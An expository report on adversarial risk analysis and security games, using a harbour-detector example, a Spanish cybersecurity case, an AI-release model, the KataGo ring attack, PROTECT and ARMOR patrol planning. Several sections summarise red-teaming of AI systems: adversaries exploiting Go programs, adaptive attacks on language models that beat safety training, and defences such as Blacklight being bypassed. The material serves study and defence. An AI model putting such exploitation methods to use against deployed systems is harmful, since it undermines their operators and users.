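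An attacker's public statements may reveal what he wants. *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling* suggests listing the attacker's objectives, giving each a weight, and using a probability distribution for the weights because the defender is unsure of them. Statements are better evidence for the list than for the weights. A group may say that it wants publicity and money without saying how much money it would give up for publicity, and it may be lying about wanting either.

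Past choices can show what an attacker was willing to give up. Suppose the harbour's detector was camera-led 60% of the time last year and intruders knew this. Disguise succeeded 34% of the time and jamming 22%, so an intruder who jammed must have been willing to give up 12 percentage points of success to avoid disguise. If seven in ten intruders jammed, about 70% of intruders have that preference. This estimate of their preferences is more useful than the raw share of jammers because it still applies if the operators change the setting. However, if the intruders did not know the setting, they may have jammed because they misjudged their chances.

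The cost of an attack is often the easiest number to find, because many tools have a market price. The Spanish case study takes the price of renting a network of hijacked computers, about €33 an hour, from a security company's report. The attacker's loss from getting caught is harder to estimate.

For the rest, analysts depend on experts, who may find it easier to rank attacks than to put numbers on them. Ríos Insua and colleagues describe a method by Wang and Bier that asks several experts to rank the attacks as the attacker would, then finds a distribution of weights on the attacker's objectives that reproduces their rankings. The method also includes an unspecified objective, in case the experts are considering something the analyst has not listed.

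### Breaking the judgement into parts

An expert estimating the probability of an attack must weigh the attacker's aims, costs and chances of success all at once. Ríos Insua and colleagues divide the question into smaller ones. In their simplest case, the attacker either attacks or does nothing, and an attack either succeeds or fails. They assign a utility of 1 to a successful attack, which is the attacker's best outcome, 0 to a failed attack, which is his worst, and a value u between 0 and 1 to doing nothing.

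The attacker's expected utility from attacking is then his estimate of the chance of success, so he attacks if that estimate is greater than u, his *deterrence threshold*. The defender needs one probability distribution for u and another for the attacker's estimate under each defence.

In their example, u averages one-third and is more likely to be low than high. The attacker thinks his chance of success is between 50% and 100% without a defence, and between 10% and 40% with one. The calculated probability of an attack is 92% without the defence and 43% with it.

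Ríos Insua and colleagues argue that this approach is more precise than asking for the attack probability directly. In their simulation, the variance of the estimate falls from 0.0556 to 0.0000224. The smaller figure reflects only the sampling error from using 10,000 random draws. For an event with a probability of two-thirds, as here, that many draws give a variance of (2/3 × 1/3) / 10,000 = 0.0000222. A million draws would reduce it a hundredfold without adding any information about the attacker. The comparison leaves out the possibility that the experts' distributions are wrong.

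People also find it hard to keep their component estimates consistent with their overall forecast. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, asked 96 people about decisions by public figures, such as whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. Participants estimated how likely the person was to act, the lowest chance of success at which that person would act, and the actual chance of success. A participant who puts the actual chance above that minimum should also judge the person more likely than not to act. About 30% of the first answers broke this rule, and 64% of participants broke it at least once. Letting participants revise their forecasts helped only slightly.

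The way a defender estimates attack probabilities can change the recommended defence. In the insider example from Joshi and colleagues, the organisation first guesses the probabilities and concludes that it should invest in staff training. It then derives them from the insider's payoffs and concludes that it should buy anomaly detection software instead. It had guessed that 5% of attacks would be large with that software in place, but the derived figure is 84%.

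The insider's payoffs explain the difference. He gets nearly 100 if the organisation leaves its defences alone after the attack, and a negative payoff if it upgrades them. He also believes that an upgrade is unlikely after a failed attack and much more likely after a successful one, so on average he does better by failing. The large attack appeals to him even though he gives it only about a 5% chance of success against anomaly detection. The organisation surely didn't mean to assume that the insider would rather fail, and an analyst would notice the problem by asking why the simulated insider makes each choice.

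### A worked example

*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* carries out the whole process for the Spanish company, which manages documents online. Its only competitor may try to take its customers by flooding its website with traffic until the site stops working. The analysts estimate the competitor's payoffs as follows:

- **Actions:** the competitor can launch between 0 and 30 attacks, each of which takes a day to prepare.
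- **Gains:** every customer the company loses goes to the competitor. The company would lose its whole market share, worth €1.5 million, after roughly five to eight days of downtime.
- **Price:** each attack costs €792, which is 24 hours of rental.
- **Detection:** experts put the chance of getting caught at 0.2% per attack. Legal costs, penalties, lost reputation and a suspension of business would then cost about €2.43 million.
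- **Attitude to risk:** the competitor is strongly attracted to gambles.

The analysts represent most of these numbers with probability distributions. The company can buy protection that absorbs hostile traffic up to a stated rate, in gigabits per second. For each level of protection, the analysts simulate 1,000 competitors and count how many attacks each competitor launches.

| Protection | Price | Attacks launched |
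|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 18 to 30 |
| 10 gigabits | €4,800 | 1 to 30 |
| 1,000 gigabits | €12,000 | 0 |

The model recommends the most expensive protection, which deters every simulated competitor, whereas the 10-gigabit protection deters none.

By rough arithmetic with the same figures, a campaign of 30 attacks costs the competitor about €24,000 in rental, plus an average of about €142,000 from the 6% chance of getting caught. The campaign brings in about €1.2 million against an unprotected company, but only about €36,000 against one with the 10-gigabit protection, because only about 3% of attacks get through. A competitor who cared about average profit would therefore leave the protected company alone, and the company could save €7,200 by choosing the cheaper protection. The simulated competitors most likely attack anyway because they are assumed to have a taste for risk, for which the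 case study gives no evidence.

*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* says that testing how the results change when the inputs vary would be especially relevant here, because so many inputs are judgements and the best options score almost the same, but it leaves those tests for later. Joshi and colleagues call such tests necessary and say the methods for them have yet to be developed.

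### How much the cost of disguise matters

The intruder's payoffs are easy to vary in the harbour example. Suppose the operators are certain that disguise lowers his payoff by 0.15, and they commit to a strategy that he can observe. Disguise is then worthwhile for him only if it succeeds at least 15 percentage points more often than jamming. The operators can therefore be camera-led up to 9/14 of the time, or about 64%, before he switches to disguise. At that limit he still jams, and they expect to miss 20.7% of attempts.

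If disguise doesn't actually reduce the opponent's payoff, he uses it and succeeds 35.7% of the time. The same happens if it reduces his payoff by 0.14, because the operators chose a probability at which he was only just willing to jam. A small error in one payoff therefore raises the miss rate by 15 percentage points.

If neither side can observe the other's strategy, the equilibrium miss rate is 27.1% whether the intruder's cost of disguise is 0 or 0.15, because each side's equilibrium probabilities depend on the *other* side's payoffs. The operators must make disguise and jamming equally attractive to the intruder, so when that cost is higher, they use the camera-led setting more often, 64% of the time instead of 43%. The intruder must make the two settings equally good for the operators, whose losses have not changed, so he still uses disguise 3/7 of the time. Against that mix, both settings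 miss 27.1% of attempts, so the miss rate is the same however often the operators use each one.

As before, the actual miss rate can exceed the equilibrium rate. If the detector is camera-led 64% of the time, an intruder for whom disguise is free could succeed 35.7% of the time. An analyst who varied the cost of disguise and saw only that the equilibrium miss rate stayed at 27.1% would wrongly conclude that the cost did not matter.

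### Intruders who stay at home

The examples so far have assumed that the intruder always makes an attempt. Suppose instead that an attempt costs him €30,000, mostly for a boat that he abandons whether or not he succeeds, and that the cargo sells for €100,000. If he cares only about average profit, he will attempt the crossing only when his chance of success is above 30%. The minimax strategy limits that chance to 27.1%, so he stays at home. If the cargo's price rises to €120,000, his threshold falls to 25% and he makes the attempt.

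With ten potential intruders a year, the model predicts no missed boats in the first case and 2.7 in the second. The detector and the operators' strategy are the same in both cases, so whether the model predicts any risk depends on one number that the operators cannot observe.

The harbour's records may not help to estimate the threshold. A year without attempted intrusions is consistent with a threshold of 28% or 80%, or with nobody wanting to get in.

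The operators can choose their strategy without knowing the threshold, provided that disguise and jamming cost the intruder the same. The minimax strategy minimizes the intruder's best chance of success, so it deters any intruder whom another strategy would deter. No strategy deters an intruder whose threshold is below 27.1%.

### Living with uncertain payoffs

One remedy is to give each uncertain payoff a range and choose the defence whose worst-case miss rate over that range is lowest. If the operators are confident only that disguise lowers the intruder's payoff by between 0.10 and 0.20, they should be camera-led 57% of the time. The intruder then jams wherever the true value lies in that range, and the operators miss 22.9% of attempts. Only the lower end of the range affects this answer. If the range starts at 0, the worst-case rule gives the minimax strategy, and the operators gain nothing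 from what they know about the intruder.

Another remedy is to use a probability distribution, as adversarial risk analysis does. The operators can then benefit from a wide range, but they give up the guarantee. The table compares several states of knowledge.

| What the operators assume about the cost of disguise | Camera-led | Expected miss rate | Miss rate if disguise is free |
|---|---|---|---|
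| Exactly 0.15 | 64% | 20.7% | 35.7% |
| Between 0.10 and 0.20, worst case | 57% | 22.9% | 32.9% |
| Between 0 and 0.30, all values equally likely | 52% | 25.8% | 30.8% |
| Nothing (minimax) | 43% | 27.1% | 27.1% |

The first three rows all centre on a cost of 0.15. Operators who are more certain expect a lower miss rate but lose more if they are wrong.

A distribution also helps in modelling deterrence. If the threshold is equally likely to be anything between 20% and 30%, about 71% of potential intruders will make an attempt against the minimax strategy. With ten potential intruders a year, the operators should expect to miss 1.9 boats. The estimate no longer jumps between 0 and 2.7, but it still depends heavily on the range. If the true range is 25% to 35%, only 21% make an attempt and the operators miss 0.6 boats.

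The operators can also report how far a payoff could change before they would choose a different defence. If they had to pick one permanent setting that intruders could see, the radar-led setting would be better as long as disguise cost less than 0.40, so they would not need a precise estimate of that cost. But the plan to be camera-led 64% of the time has no margin, because it does worse than the minimax strategy as soon as the cost falls below 0.15.

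Such a range shows whether the choice of defence is sound, but not how large the risk is. It can also mislead if the analyst varies one payoff at a time. Ríos Insua and colleagues point out that an attack's cost and benefit probably rise together, so testing each separately would miss cases in which both change.

### Payoffs in a model of AI release

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) had to assign payoffs with very little data. Their game is about an AI company whose new model is good at finding software flaws. The company can release it to everyone at once, withhold it, or give it to defenders some weeks before attackers can use it. Defenders and attackers then race to patch or exploit the same flaws.

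Landolt and colleagues set the damage from one week of exploiting a completely unpatched flaw at 1 and measure everything else in that unit. Damage falls as more users install the patch. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The company's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a cost for each week it keeps the AI model from attackers. No public data exist for that cost, so they try a range of values, then use 0.05 for their main results.

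For the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, the best head start for defenders is 24 weeks when there are two flaws. It improves defenders' welfare by 3.48 units compared with an immediate public release, and the delay costs the company 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 units. If each week of delay cost more than about 0.145 units, a 24-week head start would be worse for the company than immediate release, though a shorter one might still be worthwhile. To tell whether a real company's weekly cost is above that threshold, someone would have to express both the damage and the delay in money.

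Landolt and colleagues also test how their conclusion depends on the AI models' abilities, which they estimated with a panel of five simulated experts, all run on one language model. When they vary the abilities at random, giving defenders some head start is best in 80% to 95% of draws, depending on which model the company is releasing. The cost of delay stays at 0.05 in every draw, so the percentages do not reflect uncertainty about the company's payoffs.

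Landolt and colleagues defend the assumption of pure conflict by saying that it gives an upper bound on harm, because a real attacker who had to pay for his attacks would make fewer of them. That is correct about the attacker's motives. But the model also overstates the defenders' strength by letting them see exactly how far the attacker has got, as Landolt and colleagues acknowledge, so the total harm could still be higher than the model predicts. The company also needs to know the difference in harm between two release plans, which an upper bound on each plan does not provide. If the cost of attacking would deter most attackers even after an immediate release, a head start would prevent much less damage than the model suggests.

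## Deciding which attacks the model contains

Analysts who are unsure of a payoff can try a range of values and see whether their advice changes, but they cannot do this for an attack that nobody has thought of. For example, the harbour's bound of 27.1% does not cover an intruder who uses disguise and jamming together.

### A missing attack makes the bound too low

The worst-case loss of any mixed strategy for the operators is its largest loss across the attacks in the model, so adding an attack cannot reduce it. The value of the game is the lowest of these worst-case losses across all the operators' mixed strategies, so adding an attack cannot reduce that either.

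A model that omits an attack but is otherwise correct gives a value that is either right or too low. If it omits a defence instead, the value is either right or too high, because having an extra option can't make the operators worse off.

Suppose the test team now stages the combined attack, and the detector misses it 60% of the time when camera-led and 70% when radar-led.

| Defence | Disguise | Jamming | Both together |
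|---|---|---|---|
| Always camera-led | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| Always radar-led | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Camera-led with probability 3/7 | 27.1% | 27.1% | 65.7% |

The combined attack is the intruder's best choice against either setting, so the operators should leave the detector camera-led every night. The value of the game rises from 27.1% to 60%. If the operators keep their earlier random strategy, they will miss 66% of these intruders.

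That is 39 percentage points more than they reported, and better use of the two settings would recover only 6 of them. The omission did much more harm to the risk estimate than to the choice of strategy. But the estimate also matters for other decisions. For example, a harbour authority may decide that it needs a patrol boat if the estimate is 60% but not if it is 27%.

Many attacks can be left out of the model without changing the result. For example, the value is 27.1% with or without the fast dash through the entrance, which the detector misses 15% of the time under either setting. To check a newly discovered attack, the operators can measure its success rate against each setting and average the two, with weights of 3/7 for camera-led and 4/7 for radar-led. If the average is 27.1% or less, the value and the best strategy stay the same, but if it is higher, the value rises.

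All this applies to an upper limit, but omitting an attack can make a forecast either too high or too low. For example, if operators who use adversarial risk analysis add the dash to their model and find that every intruder prefers it, their expected miss rate falls from 25.8% to 15%.

### Why AI components have so many possible attacks

A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers. Even if an attacker could only raise or lower each number by one step, the count of possible altered images would have about 900,000 digits. Testing a sample of them gives limited reassurance, because a tiny change can alter the model's answer. The National Academies committee mentions an experiment in which an image classifier labelled altered stop signs as speed limit signs.

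Test teams also tend to start with conditions that would fool a person, such as darkness or camouflage. An AI component may work in those conditions but fail because of something no human would notice. The National Academies committee points out that a little extra sensor noise, invisible to the eye, can cause a model to make errors, and that models cannot reliably detect when an input is unlike their training data.

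An attack does not have to come through the camera. Security engineers use the term *attack surface* for all the points where an attacker can try to enter a system, affect it or extract data from it. For an AI component, these points include the training data, any data that engineers collect later for retraining, the open-source software underneath the model, the sensors, and the scene in front of them. The National Academies committee warned that attacks on ordinary software and networks may be a larger risk than the new attacks on AI. A model of cameras and radars leaves out an intruder who breaks into the harbour's computers and switches off the alarm. The committee also expected attacks on AI to evolve rapidly, as network attacks did in the early 2000s, so even a good list of attacks will go out of date.

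Many researchers avoid the problem by choosing a set of attacks that is mathematically easy to search and to certify robustness against, such as small changes to each pixel. But an intruder in a boat can't control individual pixels unless he has access to the video feed, and then he would have no reason to keep the changes small. He can paint the hull or hang a tarpaulin over the bow, which changes thousands of pixels by a large amount. His disguise also has to work from several angles and in changing light, which the pixel-based set doesn't account for.

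The set therefore contains alterations the attacker cannot make and leaves out ones he would use. The first error makes the estimated risk too high and the second makes it too low, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

### Searching for weaknesses in a Go program

The best evidence of the harm such omissions can do comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Go is a game of pure conflict, and its rules specify every legal move, so nobody can overlook one. But a strategy is a complete plan for choosing moves, and with about 10^172 possible positions, there are far too many strategies to examine. A program that is excellent against ordinary opponents might still lose to one built to find its weaknesses.

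*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluation of the board with a search through possible continuations. Each step in that search is called a *visit*, and the number of visits per move indicates how much computation goes into the choice.

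The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The adversary used this access to predict KataGo's replies, and it learned only from its own moves so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones.

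The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Training it took only 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too soon. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented this, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version.

They repeated the attack on the repaired version, and the new adversary found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but this adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the repaired version and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games against the original.

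The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, so a monitor that relied on this estimate would have flagged the attack too late.

These results put a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If each side plays each colour equally often, the value of the game is a 50% chance of losing. KataGo lost 97% of games, so its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

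### What the repairs achieved

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo did little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version and raised its win rate to 47% at 4,096 visits.

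In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two others. In one, a defender and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers trained a new Go program using a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. Some people had blamed the weakness on KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods. The researchers trained new adversaries against each finished defence.

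| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate | Attacker's training computation as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
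| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wang and colleagues gave 14% rather than 10% for the first row because they used a lower estimate of the computation needed to train KataGo. The last figure is high because it includes the computation used to train the original adversary, which the researchers used as a starting point. The extra training took less computation than training the transformer.

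All the adversaries in the table used some form of the ring attack. Another adversary found an unrelated weakness and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, though it did worse when KataGo searched more.

The repairs did make attacks harder. A fresh adversary beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 visits per move but only 4% at 4,096. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make KataGo too resource-intensive to exploit. But the nine rounds also weakened the defender in ordinary play. It lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo when both searched 4,096 visits per move.

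Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against known ones. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about the experiments, KataGo's developer explained why so many variants remained. Rings can differ in size, in what they enclose and in how they connect to other stones, so the number of possible combinations is enormous. An adversary that finds one winning variant has little reason to look for others. Finding one successful attack therefore gives little indication of how many weaknesses there are.

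A later design looks better, but on an easier test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. The mixed network lost 24% of 720 games against the original ring adversary, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. The games started from 24 openings that already contained a ring. However, they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's May 2023 version had also done well against the original adversary before a retrained one beat it.

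In these experiments, a program's strength against ordinary opponents did not usefully limit its losses to an opponent that searched for a weakness. Wang and colleagues had a copy of KataGo to practise on, whereas an intruder may not have a copy of the detector. Their adversary did much worse against two other strong Go programs that it had never trained on, winning 6.1% and 3.5% of games. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. Keeping the detector secret may prevent an intruder from discovering a weakness but not from copying a method that someone else has found.

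Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs could also be unusually vulnerable. The experiments undermine the argument that a detector must be safe against a deliberate attacker because it performs so well in routine use, but they do not give a likely miss rate for a harbour detector.

### Adding attacks by computation

Instead of listing every attack at the start, an analyst can begin with a short list and let a computer add to it. The *double oracle* method, which *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes, does this for both players:

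1. Choose a few actions for each player.
2. Solve the small game that contains only those actions.
3. For each player, search the *full* game for the best response to the other player's strategy in that solution.
4. Add any new best responses to the lists and return to step 2. Stop when neither search produces anything new.

The harbour game takes two rounds if the operators start with the camera-led setting and the intruder starts with disguise.

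| Round | Operators' list | Intruder's list | Value of small game | New best responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camera-led | Disguise | 50% | Radar-led (10% missed), both attacks together (60% missed) |
| 2 | Camera-led, radar-led | Disguise, both together | 60% | None |

When the searches end, neither player has a better response anywhere in the full game, so the solution is an equilibrium of that game even though jamming on its own never entered the small one. The searches also bound the game's value along the way. After the first round, the operators know that they can hold the miss rate to at most 60% by staying camera-led, and that the intruder can secure a miss rate of at least 10% by using disguise.

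Each round before the last adds at least one action, so the method eventually stops on any finite game. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) notes that it must add every action in the worst case, though it stops early in many games. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves that some games require exponentially many rounds.

In large games, finding even one exact best response takes too much computation. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) replace the exact search in step 3 with machine learning. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) describes the procedure. The computer plays every strategy on one list against every strategy on the other and records the average results in a payoff table. It solves that table, trains a new strategy for each player against the solution, adds the new strategies to the lists and repeats. Tseng and colleagues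 suggest that such methods might find and remove weaknesses like the ring attack, because the program would train against a varied set of opponents instead of only itself.

The guarantee no longer holds without an exact search. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) warns that the learning step may fail to find a good response, especially in complex tasks. Suppose a learned search in the harbour game finds disguise and jamming but never tries them together. The lists stop growing, and the computed value is 27.1%. The value would be the same if the combined attack did not exist, so the analyst cannot tell from the output that the search was too weak.

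The same limitation affects an application in *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), where one player chooses what the agents can see and the other chooses an attack strategy. One of the two searches is approximate, so the method reaches an approximate equilibrium. According to the paper, researchers commonly stop such methods once the value changes by less than a chosen threshold. A stable value may then mean that few good attacks remain, or only that the last search went badly.

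Other methods search for situations that cause a system to fail, without training a full opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which is quicker than training an opponent and works with many kinds of system. Whichever method an analyst uses, it can find only attacks that the simulator allows. For example, if a simulated harbour has no tarpaulins, the method cannot find an attack that involves hanging one over a vessel's bow.

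### Red teams and adaptive attacks

A red team can find attacks that the model is missing, such as the tarpaulin. The National Academies committee recommended that red teams work closely with the people who test military AI, so that later tests include each attack the red teams uncover. The US defence research agency DARPA now has a programme called SABER for red-teaming such systems. In the harbour example, a red team that discovers the combined attack adds a column for it to the table, and the test team can then measure the attack's effect.

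Researchers working to protect image classifiers learned the value of such testers through repeated failures. Someone would publish a defence that worked against existing attacks, and someone else would design an attack to get around it. *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that most defences gave limited protection or eventually failed in this way, with adversarial training as a partial exception. For example, Blacklight rejected images that closely resembled earlier ones, since attackers often send many near-copies while probing a model. Other researchers later got past it by modifying existing attacks.

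The accepted test is now an *adaptive attack*, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that designing one involves both inventing new options and finding the best settings for known ones. For example, combining disguise with jamming is a new option, and the jammer's power is a setting. Testers often neglect the settings as well, which makes a defence look stronger than it is.

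*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a similar gap in language models. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies did far better than fixed ones, which safety training had largely blocked. Newer versions were more robust in some respects and less robust in others, so the study recommends testing each version separately for each type of harm. Harbour operators who retrain their detector would likewise need to measure the old attacks again and look for new ones.

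The same study separates a model's robustness from its willingness to answer. One automated attack succeeded on 8.75% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 5.02% against Fable 5. But Fable 5.1 answered far more of the test prompts, and among the prompts each model answered, the rates were closer, at 12.1% and 9.7%. Similarly, a red team will rarely get past a detector that flags almost every boat, but the watch officer may start to ignore its alarms.

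When a red team finds nothing, the result is evidence about the attacks it tried. If one attack fails in all of 100 independent runs, the operators can be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is below about 3%. They cannot make a similar calculation for untried attacks, because the team did not choose its attacks at random from those that future intruders will use. Years of public use can also fail to reveal an attack. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had previously exploited the weaknesses they found in it.

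### Stating what the attacker can do

Operators can limit their claims to attackers whose capabilities stay within a stated limit, rather than promise protection against every conceivable attacker. Some security standards similarly define classes of attacker. For example, the harbour's operators might consider only intruders who have no access to the harbour's computers or to a copy of the detector, and who can bring at most two items from a list of ten.

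That leaves 55 choices of equipment. With two detector settings and 100 runs of each combination, the test team would need 11,000 runs, which is a lot for real boats but feasible in a simulation. A red team with the same equipment could then try to disprove the operators' claim by getting past the detector significantly more often than the stated bound. That claim is much easier to test than a general statement that the detector is "robust".

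A finite list of attacks can still be too long to check, just as Go has a finite number of positions but too many to examine one by one. An intruder can vary his speed, route and arrival time. The test team has to choose a few values for each, and the worst attack may lie between them.

Another way to declare a capability is by the effort an attack requires. Tseng and colleagues define one kind of robustness as the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. Each successful attack puts an upper limit on this amount, but a failed attack doesn't establish a lower limit, because a better training method might have succeeded with less. Testing can therefore disprove a claim that no attacker can succeed with a given amount of computation, but testing alone cannot prove it.

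An attack can also take much less effort once someone has found it. Finding the ring attack took 2,223 days of computation on a single graphics processor, but a skilled player could then carry it out without any computation. Operators who rule out an attack because finding it would take too many resources should also consider how easily others could copy it.

Declaring a capability also leaves open how many intruders exceed it. Suppose the operators think there is a 10% chance that an intruder will use an attack outside the declared set, and they assume that such an attack always succeeds. Their bound rises from 27.1% to 0.9 × 27.1% + 10% = 34.4%. The 10% is a judgement, like the probability of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" scenarios, but it may rise as the operators get better at stopping the declared attacks, because intruders then have more reason to look for others.

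## What evidence supports the estimates

The harbour's operators now have a bound of 27.1% and a forecast of 25.8%, and both depend on assumptions about intruders. An insurer could reasonably ask what evidence there is for them. The answer depends on which of these claims the operators are making:

- **The defence is better than the alternative.** Being camera-led on 52% of nights lets fewer boats through than staying radar-led.
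- **The attack forecast is right.** About 21% of intruders will use disguise.
- **The risk figure is right.** About 25.8% of attempts will succeed.

A defence can be better even if the forecast is wrong. If half of the intruders used disguise, 27.6% of attempts would succeed, compared with 40% against a detector that always relied mainly on radar, once intruders learned to jam the radar.

### How many attempts a test needs

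If the operators tried each policy for a period and compared the miss rates, they would need about 170 attempts under each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 40% and 25.8% at the 5% significance level. At ten attempts a year, both trials together would take 34 years. Distinguishing the 52% strategy from the minimax strategy would take about 18,000 attempts under each.

The risk figure is also hard to confirm. If 26 of the next 100 intruding boats got through, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 35%. Field records showing a rate clearly above the 27.1% bound would be evidence against it, but a low rate wouldn't confirm it, because intruders may not have tried the best attack.

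Most of the evidence is about whether a defence works better than the alternative. The best field evidence comes from *security games*, the commitment games that police and coastguards use to plan patrols.

### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

Since August 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR to schedule vehicle checkpoints and patrols with bomb-sniffing dogs. *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning* (Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, 2012) reports that experts supplied the formulas for the program's payoffs, which take account of passenger numbers, the cost of the buildings and the publicity an attacker would gain. The payoffs also depend on the type of attacker, who may range from an amateur to a well-funded international terrorist. The formulas are secret, so outsiders can't check them.

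Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) collected the evidence for ARMOR in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*. In the model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the terminals better than six teams scheduled uniformly at random. With equal numbers of teams, ARMOR's schedule could not have done worse, because it is optimal under the same payoffs and assumptions about attackers that the comparison used. The result indicates how large ARMOR's advantage is if the model is right.

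Taylor and colleagues also multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The strategy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. However, this test did not vary the attackers' payoffs, which are harder to estimate. They acknowledge that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily.

Evidence from the airport is weaker. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009) say that the police reported more arrests for offences such as drug violations and carrying concealed firearms after ARMOR's introduction. In January 2009, officers found firearms in seven stops. Taylor and colleagues count five arrests, although their list marks three of the seven as "no arrest". They suggest that the checkpoints are catching potential attackers at a high rate, but nobody knows how many got past.

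Other changes at the airport also make it hard to tell what ARMOR achieved. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day, kept it in one place all day and followed a fixed sequence of locations. Afterwards they moved checkpoints during the day, and a bigger budget paid for more than one. Extra checkpoints would probably find more guns under almost any schedule. Abandoning the fixed sequence must help against anyone who watches the airport, but the police could have done that without ARMOR by choosing locations at random.

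Experts who reviewed the airport's security praised ARMOR. They would probably have noticed an obvious fault, but Taylor and colleagues concede that such reviews are not very useful for measuring the system's benefit.

### Patrols in the Port of Boston

In April 2011, the US Coast Guard began using a similar program, PROTECT, to plan boat patrols in the Port of Boston. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers set it up. Risk analysts from a contracted company valued each target according to factors such as economic damage, injuries and deaths. The researchers assumed pure conflict for simplicity.

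PROTECT uses quantal response, so its simulated attackers are more likely to choose better targets but don't always do so. The parameter λ sets how precisely they choose. Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour recommended allowing for a broad range of precision, and the researchers chose values of λ between 0.5 and 4. They planned the patrols for λ = 1.5, which gave the best average result across that range. They did not use observed attack frequencies for any of these inputs.

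An and colleagues compared patrol records from before and after crews began using PROTECT. Before, patrols peaked on one day of the week and dropped sharply on another, and the most valuable areas sometimes got fewer visits than less valuable ones. With PROTECT, the weekly dip disappeared and the more valuable areas consistently got more visits. This is good evidence that the crews carried out the plan, which any guarantee from a solved game requires, but not of how attackers responded.

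Whether a schedule is random can be hard to tell by looking at it. One user suspected a fault because no patrol had started at 4 am or 4 pm during a 60-day test. But if each of 60 patrols is equally likely to start at any of 24 hours, about two hours will have no patrols on average.

The Coast Guard also set up a team of mock attackers, who assessed the port from the point of view of someone linked to al-Qaeda. They judged that the patrols deterred attacks more effectively after PROTECT was introduced. The same team had given the boat crews better guidance on how to patrol, so it was partly assessing its own work. An and colleagues credit both PROTECT and the guidance for the improvement. Unlike in Los Angeles, the improvement did not come from extra resources.

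Together, the two deployments provide reasonable evidence that a randomized schedule is better than a predictable one, but much weaker evidence that solving a game is better than a simpler way of randomizing. Terrorist attacks are also too rare to test a forecast of which target an attacker will choose.

Researchers have also used security games to plan patrols against poachers, who strike often and leave snares behind. Rangers can therefore check whether the snares are where the model predicted. They also need to search some areas that the model rates as safe, or they will find snares only where they expected them.

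### People playing the attacker

Laboratory experiments can provide hundreds of attacks in a short time. In an experiment by An and colleagues, players of an online game chose one of eight targets to attack, while the defender had up to three guards. The players could see the payoffs and the exact probability that a guard was at each target. They started with $8 and won or lost 10 cents per point.

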